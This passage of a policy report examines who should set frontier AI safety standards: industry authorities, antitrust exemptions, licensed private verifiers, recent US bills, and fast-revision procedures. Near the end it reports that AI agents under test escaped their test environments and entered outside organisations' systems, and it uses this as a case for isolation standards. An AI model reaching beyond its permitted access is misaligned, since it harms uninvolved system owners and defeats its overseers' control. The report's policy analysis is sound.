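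In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reports that he agreed AI needs safeguards but questioned who would write the rules, whether other companies could take part and whom the rules would protect.

SAFA's reported membership plans give him some grounds for concern. According to 李, SAFA would probably leave Meta and many developers of open models out of its first evaluations but could apply its standards to them once their models were capable enough. SAFA itself would set the thresholds. So a company might have to meet a requirement that it had no say in when the founders wrote it two years earlier.

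Developers of open models would be especially exposed. Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a model within a day of finding a serious flaw. Google could do that with a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The rule would have a safety benefit, but it would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors. An outsider could not easily tell which of these effects had persuaded the committee.

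An American antitrust case began in much the same way. In 1980 a private association was about to vote on whether to approve plastic pipes for wiring in its electrical code, which many states and cities turned into law. Steel producers, whose pipes would have faced new competition, recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court confirmed that the leading steel producer could be liable under antitrust law. Three founders who wrote all the rules themselves would not need to pack a meeting to get their way, as the steel producers did.

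Hassabis's proposal would partly address this by giving open-source developers a place on the board, treating open and closed models alike, and letting any organisation qualify as a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. Its exemption for weaker models also answers some of the criticism from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council. Ya Libnan reports that Sacks called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture" because large companies could absorb its fixed costs but businesses with many small, specialised models could not. Safety advocates object to exempting weaker models too readily, since people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

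FINRA's competitors and smaller members have legal protections that a private authority would not automatically offer. By law, FINRA must give its members fair representation, divide its fees fairly and avoid unnecessary burdens on competition. A firm that FINRA refuses to admit can ask the SEC to review the decision. If SAFA had no supervisor, a developer that it treated unfairly could complain to SAFA or go to court.

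### Do the companies need an exemption from antitrust law?

Competitors can usually agree on a common test without breaking the law. They take a greater legal risk if they agree on when to release products or how fast to improve them, because customers could end up with less choice and higher prices. Hassabis wanted his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown, and in September Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier companies could coordinate on safety standards.

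Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal antitrust enforcers, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Fladgate reports that he said this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the request for exemptions "a ruse".

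The companies have a reasonable argument for legal certainty. Anthropic might want to delay a dangerous model but fear that OpenAI would release a similar one first. The safest course might be for both to wait, but their lawyers could advise them not to discuss it. An antitrust exemption might let them talk. It could also let them delay a harmless but expensive model, or agree to keep prices high while both waited.

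A 2004 act already limits the damages that standards organisations may have to pay in antitrust cases if they notify the authorities of their work. It does not protect the companies that take part, and it covers only organisations whose procedures are open, balanced and based on consensus, and include a right of appeal. To qualify, SAFA would have to adopt some of the procedures that make traditional standards organisations slow.

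A public supervisor could solve much of the antitrust problem. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why. The law let the exchange regulate its members, but the SEC had no power to review that decision, so the Court applied antitrust law. In 1975 the Court protected the same exchange from an antitrust claim about fixed commissions, because the SEC did supervise those. The AI companies would therefore have a better case for an exemption if a government agency had to approve each agreement and could end it.

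A narrow antitrust exemption could cover agreements on tests, incident reports and temporary delays in response to a specified danger, but not agreements on prices, customers or ordinary product plans. Publishing the agreements, except for details that would help an attacker, would let competitors challenge them. The White House Accord doesn't provide this kind of review, and SAFA couldn't provide it for itself.

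### A design that limits industry money

In July 2026, when a supervised body still seemed likely, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that its legal form mattered less than five questions Hassabis's plan left open. They suggested an answer to each.

| Question | Difficulty | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would pay for the body that judges them | Keep their money out of the specifications |
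| National security | Test results could be state secrets, and the body would attract spies | Agree in advance which findings are public, confidential or classified |
| Legitimacy | Allied governments and the public may distrust an American industry body | Reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups |
| Access and talent | Companies can limit what testers see and hire the best ones | Tie companies' funding to access, including to unreleased models, and create careers in evaluation |
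| Measurement | Tests quickly become too easy, and models change after testing | Certify processes and continuous monitoring, and call early results provisional |

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a well-chosen board is enough to ensure independence, and would instead split the work among separate organisations with separate budgets. FINRA's public governors outnumber those from the industry, but public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too, and the board's priorities can gradually move away from the public's.

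One organisation would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would take no money from AI companies. Companies could pay for the shared testing infrastructure through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. For example, national security researchers at RAND might work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group.

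For the hypothetical nerve-agent standard, the first organisation would decide that a model must refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests. The second would build the software that sends the requests and records the answers, and the third would run the test and report the score. A company that paid for the software could not use its contribution to lower the 99 per cent threshold.

Funding from AI companies might influence how AI systems are tested. If the companies pay only for software that tests single answers, evaluators will struggle to examine an agent that works for days, whatever the specification requires. Whoever writes the specifications should therefore also be able to commission testing tools, which would require some money from outside the industry.

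Finding that money is the hardest part of the proposal. A government could provide it, but a new administration could withdraw it, and a charity might get its own funds from people who made their fortunes in AI. American accounting has used a compulsory fee instead. Until 2002 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose rules listed companies must follow, depended partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms. Congress replaced these with a fee based on each listed company's market value, so the industry still pays but no company can threaten to stop.

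The board's decisions before and after the change are some evidence that the source of its money affects how well it resists pressure. In 1994 it dropped a plan to make companies count stock options as an expense, after heavy lobbying and a Senate vote of 88 to 9 against it. It issued such a rule in 2004, even though the House had voted that summer to block most of it. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had changed public opinion by then, so the new fee may explain only part of why the board held firm.

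Nguyen and colleagues would reject even a compulsory fee for the specifications, because they don't want any money an AI company generates to influence the specifications. That seems stricter than necessary if the law fixes the amount and companies have no say in how the body spends it. But SAFA's founders could not impose such a fee on themselves and their competitors, so Congress would have to create it and could name a public supervisor in the same law.

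## Could several licensed private bodies set or verify the standards?

A government that doubts both its own expertise and the authority that AI companies are planning could license several private bodies and let developers choose among them. California enacted a voluntary version of this in September 2026, and a bill in Congress would make it compulsory for the largest developers. Under both the law and the bill, private bodies would check what developers do, but it is less clear who would decide what level of safety is enough.

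### What is a regulatory market?

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government decides what outcome it wants, licenses private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, and requires AI developers to buy the services of one of them. The regulators work out how to reach the outcome, and the government checks that they reach it.

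In an easy case such as self-driving cars, a government could set a maximum number of serious injuries per million kilometres. One private regulator might inspect every software update, while another might fit monitoring devices in the cars. Each would keep its licence as long as its clients' cars stayed within the limit, and a carmaker could choose whichever method cost it less.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private regulators would compete on price and method, but not on how far they achieve public goals, because the government sets that level for all of them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they add that private regulators could tailor their services to countries with different goals, without a global agreement. They also accept that such markets will not work in all circumstances.

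### Dean Ball's version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the idea for the companies that build the most advanced models. His system is voluntary and works in six steps:

1. A legislature sets up a government commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer can opt in to one body's oversight or stay outside the system.
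3. The body checks whether the developer meets a "heightened standard of care" and, if so, certifies it.
4. In return, the law protects the developer from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of its models.
5. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licences.
6. A body can withdraw its certificate from a developer that stops complying, and the commission can revoke the licence of a body that neglects its work.

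Under Ball's plan, if a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital normally could not make the developer pay. The developer would still have to obey civil rights and consumer protection laws, because the plan mainly concerns physical harm and loss of property.

Like some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed, Ball would have private bodies certify companies instead of single models. Each body would also oversee the models that a company uses only internally. It could pass safety findings between competitors, who might break antitrust law by sharing them directly.

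Developers will accept strict oversight only if the liability protection is valuable enough to them. A developer that expects to lose few lawsuits will not accept much inconvenience to avoid them, so the bodies would have to keep their standards mild or lose its business. Companies had similar influence over the experts who wrote the EU's code of practice, because the companies could refuse to sign it. Victims would also bear part of the cost of the protection, since the hospital would lose its claim even if the body's tests had been poor.

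### Would competition make standards better and faster?

The argument about speed is fairly convincing. A private body can replace a weak test without winning a vote of 45 countries or waiting for its rivals to agree. If the new test finds problems that other bodies missed, those bodies can copy it. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" and prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his framework, so both had a stake in the idea.

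No government has yet run such a market for frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence that it would be faster. Its speed would depend largely on the terms of the licence. If officials had to approve every change of method, the private bodies could update their tests only as quickly as officials approved the changes.

The argument about quality is weaker. A developer can easily compare prices and waiting times, but only the government has a strong reason to care whether the oversight works, and it may not be able to tell. Officials can compare two car safety regulators within a year or so because car accidents happen often, but AI catastrophes, if they happen at all, should be too rare for that kind of comparison.

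Suppose a careless body oversees five developers, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of no catastrophe in five years is about 78 per cent. If a careful body with five similar clients cut each developer's yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, that chance would be about 98 per cent. After five years, the government would probably have seen no catastrophe under either body, although one had allowed ten times as much risk as the other.

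Officials could look for earlier signs by investigating near misses or repeating some of the bodies' tests. But they would need specialists to do this, and the shortage of specialists in government is one of the main reasons for using private bodies.

### Will developers choose the most lenient body?

Critics expect developers to pick whichever body is least strict. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with credit-rating agencies fits competing private bodies even better than it fits a single industry-funded authority, because the government registers several agencies and bond sellers choose among them.

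In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied how competition from Fitch affected the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch gained market share, their ratings became more favourable and worse at predicting which companies would default.

Car inspections show a similar pattern. Victor Bennett and colleagues examined about 28 million emissions tests in New York State in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere the next time.

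Frontier AI differs from both cases in ways that could make the licensed bodies stricter or more lenient. Some developers may want a demanding certificate because it would reassure hospitals, banks and insurers. However, there are very few developers. If three bodies shared six clients equally, a body that lost one client would lose half its income. That gives it a stronger reason to be lenient than a garage has with any single driver.

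Ball's main safeguard is that the government can revoke a body's licence. The threat would be stronger if revoking the licence also ended the liability protection of every developer the body had certified, because developers would then have a reason to avoid lax bodies. But a government may hesitate to close one of only two or three bodies. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving four large firms to audit most big companies. When US prosecutors settled a serious tax-shelter case with one of the four, KPMG, in 2005, many observers thought the prosecutors were partly afraid of losing another large firm.

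Better evidence supports changing who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues described a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They chose some factories at random, assigned their auditors by lot, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

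A government could adapt this for AI by licensing several bodies and assigning one to each developer for a year or two. The bodies would still compete on method, since the government could give more work to those that found the most real problems. But developers could no longer choose their own body, so a voluntary scheme would attract fewer of them.

### California lets verifiers propose their own methods

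California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's plan. In the 2025 drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time. Certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove, and then dropped the presumption in January 2026.

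By June the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for developers that wanted to go beyond that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about AI in fields as different as health care and finance. TechNet, a trade association, warned that developers would face conflicting rules in different states. Legislators removed the commission in August. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate had passed the bill 31 to 7 in January and approved the final version 39 to 0.

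*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor signed on 9 September, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Each applicant must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. The agency must consider existing standards when it sets the criteria and must convene working groups to help identify standards. But the law does not require anyone to write a safety standard, or require all the verifiers to apply the same one.

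This gap matters because two designated verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In the nerve-agent example, one might require the model to refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the other only 90 per cent. A hospital that knew only that a designated body had verified the model could not tell which threshold the model had met.

The law limits the damage by giving verification little legal weight. No developer has to hire a verifier, and a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. This also gives developers little reason to take part. Verifiers can charge market rates but cannot make payment depend on the result, so a developer cannot offer a bonus for a good report. The developer can still hire a different verifier the following year.

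A companion law, AB 1405, covers people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must register with the same agency from 1 January 2029 and follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones are available. Standards for established subjects, such as quality management, could come from ISO. For a new danger that no standards organisation has covered, the law leaves the choice to the auditor, who must tell the agency which standards it applies.

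AB 1405 also contains rules on independence. Auditors may not check their own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the client in the work being audited. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed version bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a favorable report and apply for a job with the client the day after the audit ends.

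### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. The bill would require large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year from 2028.

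The Assembly Committee reports that the auditors would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover how to collect and record evidence, but not how much risk an AI developer may take. The developer makes many of those choices in its own framework, so an auditor could confirm that it had kept every promise in the framework even if the framework was weak.

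Under the federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), verifiers would judge whether the plan itself is good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

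The bill would require each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The verifier would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw the report.

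The under secretary and the verifiers would share the work of setting the standard. The under secretary would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them every year. Each verifier would propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them up to date, and the under secretary could license it only after finding every part of its plan adequate. American law on credit ratings is much weaker, because it forbids the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the rating agencies' methods.

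The bill defines an acceptable level of risk as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Applying this definition takes a great deal of judgment. Consider a model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, or about $13 billion at $13 million per life, which is close to the value that US agencies use in such calculations. A verifier that used this method would pass the model. Another verifier might refuse to treat a disaster on that scale as an ordinary loss. Unless the under secretary specified in the licensing rules how to weigh such risks, developers could choose a verifier whose method would pass their models.

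The bill does include a strong deterrent to leniency. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A verifier would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, which would give it a reason to update them before the government complained.

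| Law or bill | Must developers hire a verifier or auditor? | Who writes the standard it applies? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Left open; each verifier proposes its own methods |
| California AB 1405 | Only if another law requires an audit | Standards organisations, where a suitable standard exists; otherwise left open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer writes its safety framework, within the bill's requirements |
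| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if they are very large | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements; each verifier writes its methods and the department approves them |

### Where would the public be heard?

A consensus committee publishes one draft, so a consumer group knows where to send its comments. If five licensed bodies each revised their standards twice a year, the group would have ten drafts to read. Charities that struggled to follow the EU's code of practice could hardly keep up with five organisations.

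California's law does little to solve this. The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". When legislators removed the state's role in writing standards, they also removed a seven-member commission that would have guaranteed one seat for civil society and another for workers.

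Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone could comment on the Commerce Department's licensing rules, because the bill uses the normal federal rulemaking procedure. But the tests would be set out in the verifiers' plans, and the bill's licensing requirements do not mention public comment on those plans. Expert panels could advise the under secretary on whether to grant a licence, which would improve the technical review but would not give affected groups a say.

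As a condition of the licence, a government could require each body to publish its draft standards, accept comments from anyone and explain why it rejected the main objections. The licensing agency could collect the drafts in one place and open them for comment at the same time, so that a trade union, for example, could send a single submission about all of them. The union could not block a standard, but the agency could refuse to renew the licence of a body that routinely ignored comments.

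The acceptable level of risk should be decided outside the private bodies, because it should not vary with the verifier a developer hires. In Hadfield and Clark's model, the government sets the required outcome. A legislature or regulator could consult the public on the risk level once, before licensing any verifiers, and leave the private bodies to consult on how to measure it. Developers could still look for the cheapest verifier, but every verifier would have to apply the same limit.

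## Which procedures let a body revise a standard quickly and still consult?

Bodies that set AI safety standards will have to revise them often. Repeating the full procedure each time would take too long, but if a few people could change the text in private, everyone else would lose their say. Standards organisations, accountants and security regulators have looked for procedures between these two. Some let a small group change only certain parts of a text. Others publish a temporary version first, or consult after a rule has taken effect.

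### A stable core and a technical annex

A committee can split a standard into a core document and an annex. The core sets out duties that should last, such as testing a model before release, and goes through the full consensus procedure. The annex holds details that go out of date quickly, including test questions, tools and thresholds, and a smaller group can revise it.

NIST listed the approved encryption methods for FIPS 140-2, its security standard for encryption products, in annexes separate from the core standard. It published the standard in 2001 and left the core largely unchanged until a successor took over in 2019, while its staff updated the annexes many times. If researchers broke a method, NIST could take it off the list without reopening the rest of the standard.

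Some people who work on AI standards expect a similar split. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a panel in February 2026 that process standards should last fairly well but that specific evaluations would need updating as models advance, according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026).

ISO and IEC already have two procedures that could support this design. One lets them appoint a maintenance agency for a standard that needs frequent changes and decide how much authority to give it. ISO's two-letter country codes, such as FR for France, have a maintenance agency.

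A committee can also publish a standard as a database and change one entry at a time. The ISO/IEC rules treat a change to an entry as maintenance, so it does not need a new project. With the default times, a change takes about 28 weeks:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Prepare the request | Up to 4 weeks |
| Collect comments from national experts | 8 weeks |
| Revise the entry | Up to 4 weeks |
| Hold the national vote | 6 weeks |
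| Report the result | Up to 4 weeks |
| Publish | 2 weeks |

An ordinary standard can take another 68 weeks after the committee agrees on it. The database procedure saves time while still letting countries block a change, because they vote on each one under the usual thresholds. Even so, at Anthropic's estimated doubling time, AI time horizons would roughly triple while a committee updated one entry.

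ISO and IEC designed the procedure for items such as definitions and product data. A numerical threshold would fit into a database more easily than a complete test method. The committee must first create the database through the ordinary stages.

A small annex group could weaken a standard without changing the core. In the nerve-agent example, the core would set the 99 per cent threshold and the annex would list the requests. If the group replaced the hardest requests with easy ones, a worse model could pass. AI companies would therefore have good reason to want their own people in the group.

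To guard against this, the group could run the old and new requests on the same models and publish both scores. If a model that failed the old test passed the new one, the full committee would have to approve the change. A limit on the seats held by any one interest would also help, as would a short period in which, say, five national bodies could send a change back to the committee.

### Provisional documents

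When the need is urgent, ISO and IEC can publish a document with less agreement than a full standard requires. The quickest type is a publicly available specification. Its only compulsory stage is an eight-week ballot, and a simple majority of the participating countries that vote can approve it.

If all 45 participating countries in the joint AI subcommittee voted, 23 could approve a specification. A full standard would need 34, because no more than a quarter of the votes can be against it. Countries that oppose a specification are still consulted, but they need about twice as many votes to block it as they would to block a full standard.

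The committee's chair can also start the ballot on a document that another organisation has already published, without first asking the members. For example, the Frontier Model Forum could write guidance on testing agents, and it could become an ISO specification a few months later. This would save the committee most of the drafting, but companies would have written the text, and ISO and IEC do not require a public enquiry before the vote.

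The committee can use a technical specification for a subject still under development. Like a publicly available specification, it has an eight-week ballot, but two-thirds of the voting participants must approve it, which is a higher threshold. Neither type may conflict with an existing international standard. However, ISO and IEC allow competing publicly available specifications on the same subject, so a company might be able to choose the easier of two tests.

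Workshop agreements involve even fewer people. In Europe, the participants in a workshop approve their own text, with no public enquiry and no vote by national bodies, according to training material from Standards Norway (2024). Only the interests that join the workshop are represented. This can work well for six laboratories that want to report test results in the same format, but it is a poor way to decide how much risk the public should accept, because the public does not take part.

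Provisional texts can easily become permanent, because companies build their procedures around them, auditors learn to check them, and the committee moves on to other work. ISO and IEC therefore withdraw a publicly available specification after six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. European workshop agreements last three years and can be renewed for another three.

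Six years is far too long for AI tests. A body could instead set a limit of 12 months and allow one extension after a public consultation. Legislators could also refuse to give a provisional text any special legal weight, which would give companies that want a presumption of conformity a reason to help finish the full standard.

### Weighing objections instead of counting them

In working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the chair asks who objects to a proposal and why, instead of holding a formal vote. The group must consider each technical objection. If it answers the objection or decides that the flaw is worth accepting, the chair can declare "rough consensus" and go ahead, even if the objector still disagrees.

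*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains why the number of people on each side should not alone decide whether a text goes forward. An unanswered technical objection from five people can hold up a text that a hundred others support, but an objection the group has already answered does not have to stop the text, even if a hundred people repeat it. A company therefore gains little by sending more employees to a meeting unless they bring new arguments.

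Suppose a working group proposes a test for whether attackers can hijack an AI agent through its email. One evaluator objects that the test ignores calendar invitations, which the agent also reads. The chair cannot dismiss the objection just because everyone else likes the test. The group has to add invitations, show that the email test already covers the problem, or explain why it can leave them out for now.

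Resnick recommends asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" because people often object to a proposal when they simply prefer another. He also warns against trading objections. If two engineers each agree to stop criticising the other's proposal, the group appears to agree, but the text contains two unsolved problems.

The IETF has been slow in recent years, even though its method sounds fast. Huitema's *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* found that the average document took three years and four months from first draft to publication, a little longer than ISO's longest planning track. Working groups took two years and ten months of that, wider review and approval took three to four months, and final editing took about the same.

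The IETF's documents took 469 days on average in 2001 and 1,170 days in 2020. It relied on rough consensus in both years, so that rule cannot explain the slowdown. The number of people and reviews involved grew over that period.

Rough consensus seems to shorten the end of the process. The IETF needs six to eight months after the working group finishes, about half as long as ISO and IEC allow. But rough consensus does little to help engineers write a good text sooner.

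Rough consensus also gives the chair a lot of power. A chair who works for OpenAI might be too quick to decide that the group has answered an objection from Google. Resnick expects a chair who overrules an objection to give reasons, and the objector can appeal. An AI standards body could add a deadline for appeals and choose chairs who do not work for any company the standard covers. The IETF does not always follow its own principles, though. Resnick admits that many of its decisions had become hard to distinguish from votes.

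Rough consensus suits technical disagreements best. A chair can judge whether a test misses an attack, but has no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. A body could therefore use rough consensus for the annex and leave decisions about acceptable risk to whoever approves the core.

### A task force for urgent questions

In 1984 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules, created the Emerging Issues Task Force because its own procedure could be too slow for new problems. The task force could interpret existing principles but not invent new ones. It had 10 to 15 members and reached a consensus if no more than three objected, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*.

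The task force was productive at first. By the end of the 1980s it had considered 200 issues and agreed on 131, according to another page from the SEC Historical Society. It had failed to agree on 25, and the rest had gone to other bodies or were still under consideration. *FASB Rolling out New Process Next Year to Leverage Emerging Issues Task Force* (Lugo, 2023) reports that the task force dealt with 30 to 40 issues in some years and that its decisions took effect right after its meetings.

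The board gradually took back control, first by ratifying the task force's decisions and then by making them part of its full procedure. Since 2024 the task force has again chosen its own subjects, but it can only recommend a solution to the board.

One of its first recommendations under the new system dealt with companies that replace an old loan with a new one from several lenders. Accountants had found it difficult and expensive to work out whether such a company had changed its old debt or paid it off. The board took up the project on 20 November 2024, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds November 20 Meeting* (2024). It published a draft rule on 30 April 2025 and allowed 30 days for comments (FASB, *Accounting for Debt Exchanges*, 2025).

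The board voted unanimously on 3 September 2025 to finalise the rule, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Debt Exchange Accounting Plan Nears Finish Line After Board Vote* (2025). The board had taken up the project about nine and a half months earlier and had let the public comment in between.

But in March 2026 the board put off further work until it had considered feedback from its council on private companies and from a wider consultation on its agenda, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds March 18 Meeting* (2026). Five months later it started a broader project that would change how companies account for most modified or exchanged debt (Deloitte's *FASB Holds August 26 Meeting* (2026) lists its first decisions). A narrow fix might therefore have needed replacing soon anyway. Still, companies were waiting for a new rule 21 months after the board took up a question that its experts had already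 answered.

An AI task force could settle questions that a standard's authors did not foresee. For example, if a standard requires tests "before release", the task force could decide whether a company must run them before letting 10,000 employees use the model. The EU's AI Office already discusses such questions with the companies that signed its code of practice. ISO and IEC have a more limited procedure, in which a group must answer an accepted request for clarification within four weeks but cannot change any requirement.

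A task force also tends to draw on the same few people. Accounting Today reported that the accounting task force's new members in 2024 included the chief accountants of PwC, EY and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms. *Early Warning System—or Echo Chamber?* (Lugo, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior accountant who complained that FASB reused the same people across its advisory groups and that the four largest firms had seats on nearly all of them. The accountant also said that advisers often never learned why the staff had ignored their advice.

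These are one person's impressions, but the risk they describe would be greater in AI, where fewer companies employ the relevant experts. Rotating the members would reduce it, and so would requiring the task force to publish a reply to each main objection. The task force also needs people who do the practical work. When FASB reviewed its rules on leases, it admitted that it had not fully weighed the cost, partly because many companies had expected their existing systems to be adequate. For an AI standard, the engineers who run a company's test systems might spot such a problem before its policy staff did.

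### Rules that take effect before the consultation

In an emergency, a regulator can impose a rule first and ask for comments later. On 7 May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. Twenty days later, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued binding cybersecurity rules for pipeline operators under a power that lets it skip the usual public consultation. Operators had to name a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents within 12 hours.

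In July 2021 TSA issued a second, more detailed directive. Pipeline companies complained that some of its technical requirements did not suit their equipment, and in July 2022 TSA replaced it with a version that specified the results operators had to achieve and gave them more choice of method. TSA issued a rule quickly, but it needed a year of experience and criticism to write a good one.

The temporary rules also lasted much longer than an emergency. TSA kept renewing them and did not propose permanent rules, with a full public consultation, until November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

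Agencies that issue a rule first and ask for comments afterwards do not always respond to them. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office examined major rules that agencies had issued without consulting on a draft. The agencies had asked for comments on 77 of these rules, but for 26 of those 77 they neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. People who comment on a rule already in force also have less influence, because companies have spent money complying with it and officials have defended it in public.

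CEN and CENELEC's October 2025 package had a similar weakness, since it let them publish a standard and deal with the enquiry comments in the next edition. A better procedure would make an interim rule lapse on a fixed date unless the body had published its replies to comments and voted again. The body should also have to name the danger that justifies skipping consultation and limit the rule to that danger. Otherwise it could start treating every delay as an emergency.

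A private standards body cannot force companies to obey an interim text unless they agreed to in advance. For example, members of an industry authority could sign a contract to follow emergency rules for up to six months. A government could instead give a regulator the power to enforce the text and ask the standards body to draft it.

### When should a revision start?

A fixed expiry date is stricter than a scheduled review, because the text lapses if nobody acts. IETF working drafts, for example, expire after six months unless someone updates them. If a safety standard expired, though, companies could be left with no requirement. The committee could avoid this by keeping the core in force and letting only the annex expire, with one short extension if the replacement is late.

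Fixed review dates work badly when progress is uneven. FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed useful as a test for about 14 months, so a committee that had planned to review it after two years would have been about ten months late. The committee could instead have promised to start work on a harder test as soon as any model solved half the problems.

Companies' safety policies already use triggers like this to decide when a model needs stronger protection. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies also file plans with a public authority before a crisis. Each plan would state what triggers action and what the organisation will then do. A standards body could publish such a plan for its own revisions. For example, if a model scored above 80 per cent on a test, the annex group would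 have 60 days to propose a replacement.

A trigger is useful only if people can agree on whether it has occurred. Pistillo criticises company safety policies for lacking clear ways to update them, and cites British government advice that several observers with the same information should reach the same answer. He also wants to list precursory capabilities, which models acquire before the dangerous ones. If a standards body began its revision when a model acquired a listed capability, it could have the new test ready before the danger arrived.

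Mengesha warns that false alarms from badly chosen triggers make people distrust the system and press for weaker rules, while a threshold set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. The developer usually sees a test result before anyone else. If that result would bring stricter rules, the developer has a reason to test less thoroughly or report late.

Independent testers should therefore also be able to trigger a revision, and the body should set a deadline for reviewing the standard in case nobody reports anything. A trigger should start a revision rather than change the requirements automatically, so that the body has time to check the reported result and consult the people affected.

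Frequent revision can make it hard for companies to keep up. A start-up might finish preparing for one version just as the next comes out, while Google could assign a team to follow every change. The payment card industry reduces this burden by letting versions of its security standard overlap. It published version 4.0 in March 2022, kept the previous version valid until March 2024, and gave companies another year to meet many of the new requirements.

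Two years would be too long for most AI tests. A body could instead combine ordinary changes into two releases a year, give companies three months to adopt each one, and allow immediate changes only for serious flaws. Each release should list the changed requirements so that small companies don't have to compare two long documents line by line.

### An illustration: isolating the systems where companies test agents

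In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had entered computer systems outside the test environment. Some of those systems belonged to organisations uninvolved in the tests.

A standard on isolating test environments could use the core-and-annex design. The core might require a company to keep agents away from systems it has no permission to use, monitor them throughout a test, be able to stop the test at once, and report any breach. The annex would list the technical checks for agents of different abilities. A breach at any company would trigger a review of the annex.

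The table estimates how long each procedure would have taken if work had started on 1 August 2026 and moved at the pace of an earlier case or of the procedure's official schedule. The dates are illustrative, not a forecast. A "first usable text" includes a public draft that companies could choose to follow.

| Procedure | Basis for the estimate | First usable text | Consulted text |
|---|---|---|---|
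| Interim government rule | TSA's pipeline directives: 20 days to the first, about 14 months to the improved version | August 2026 | October 2027, after comments mainly from industry |
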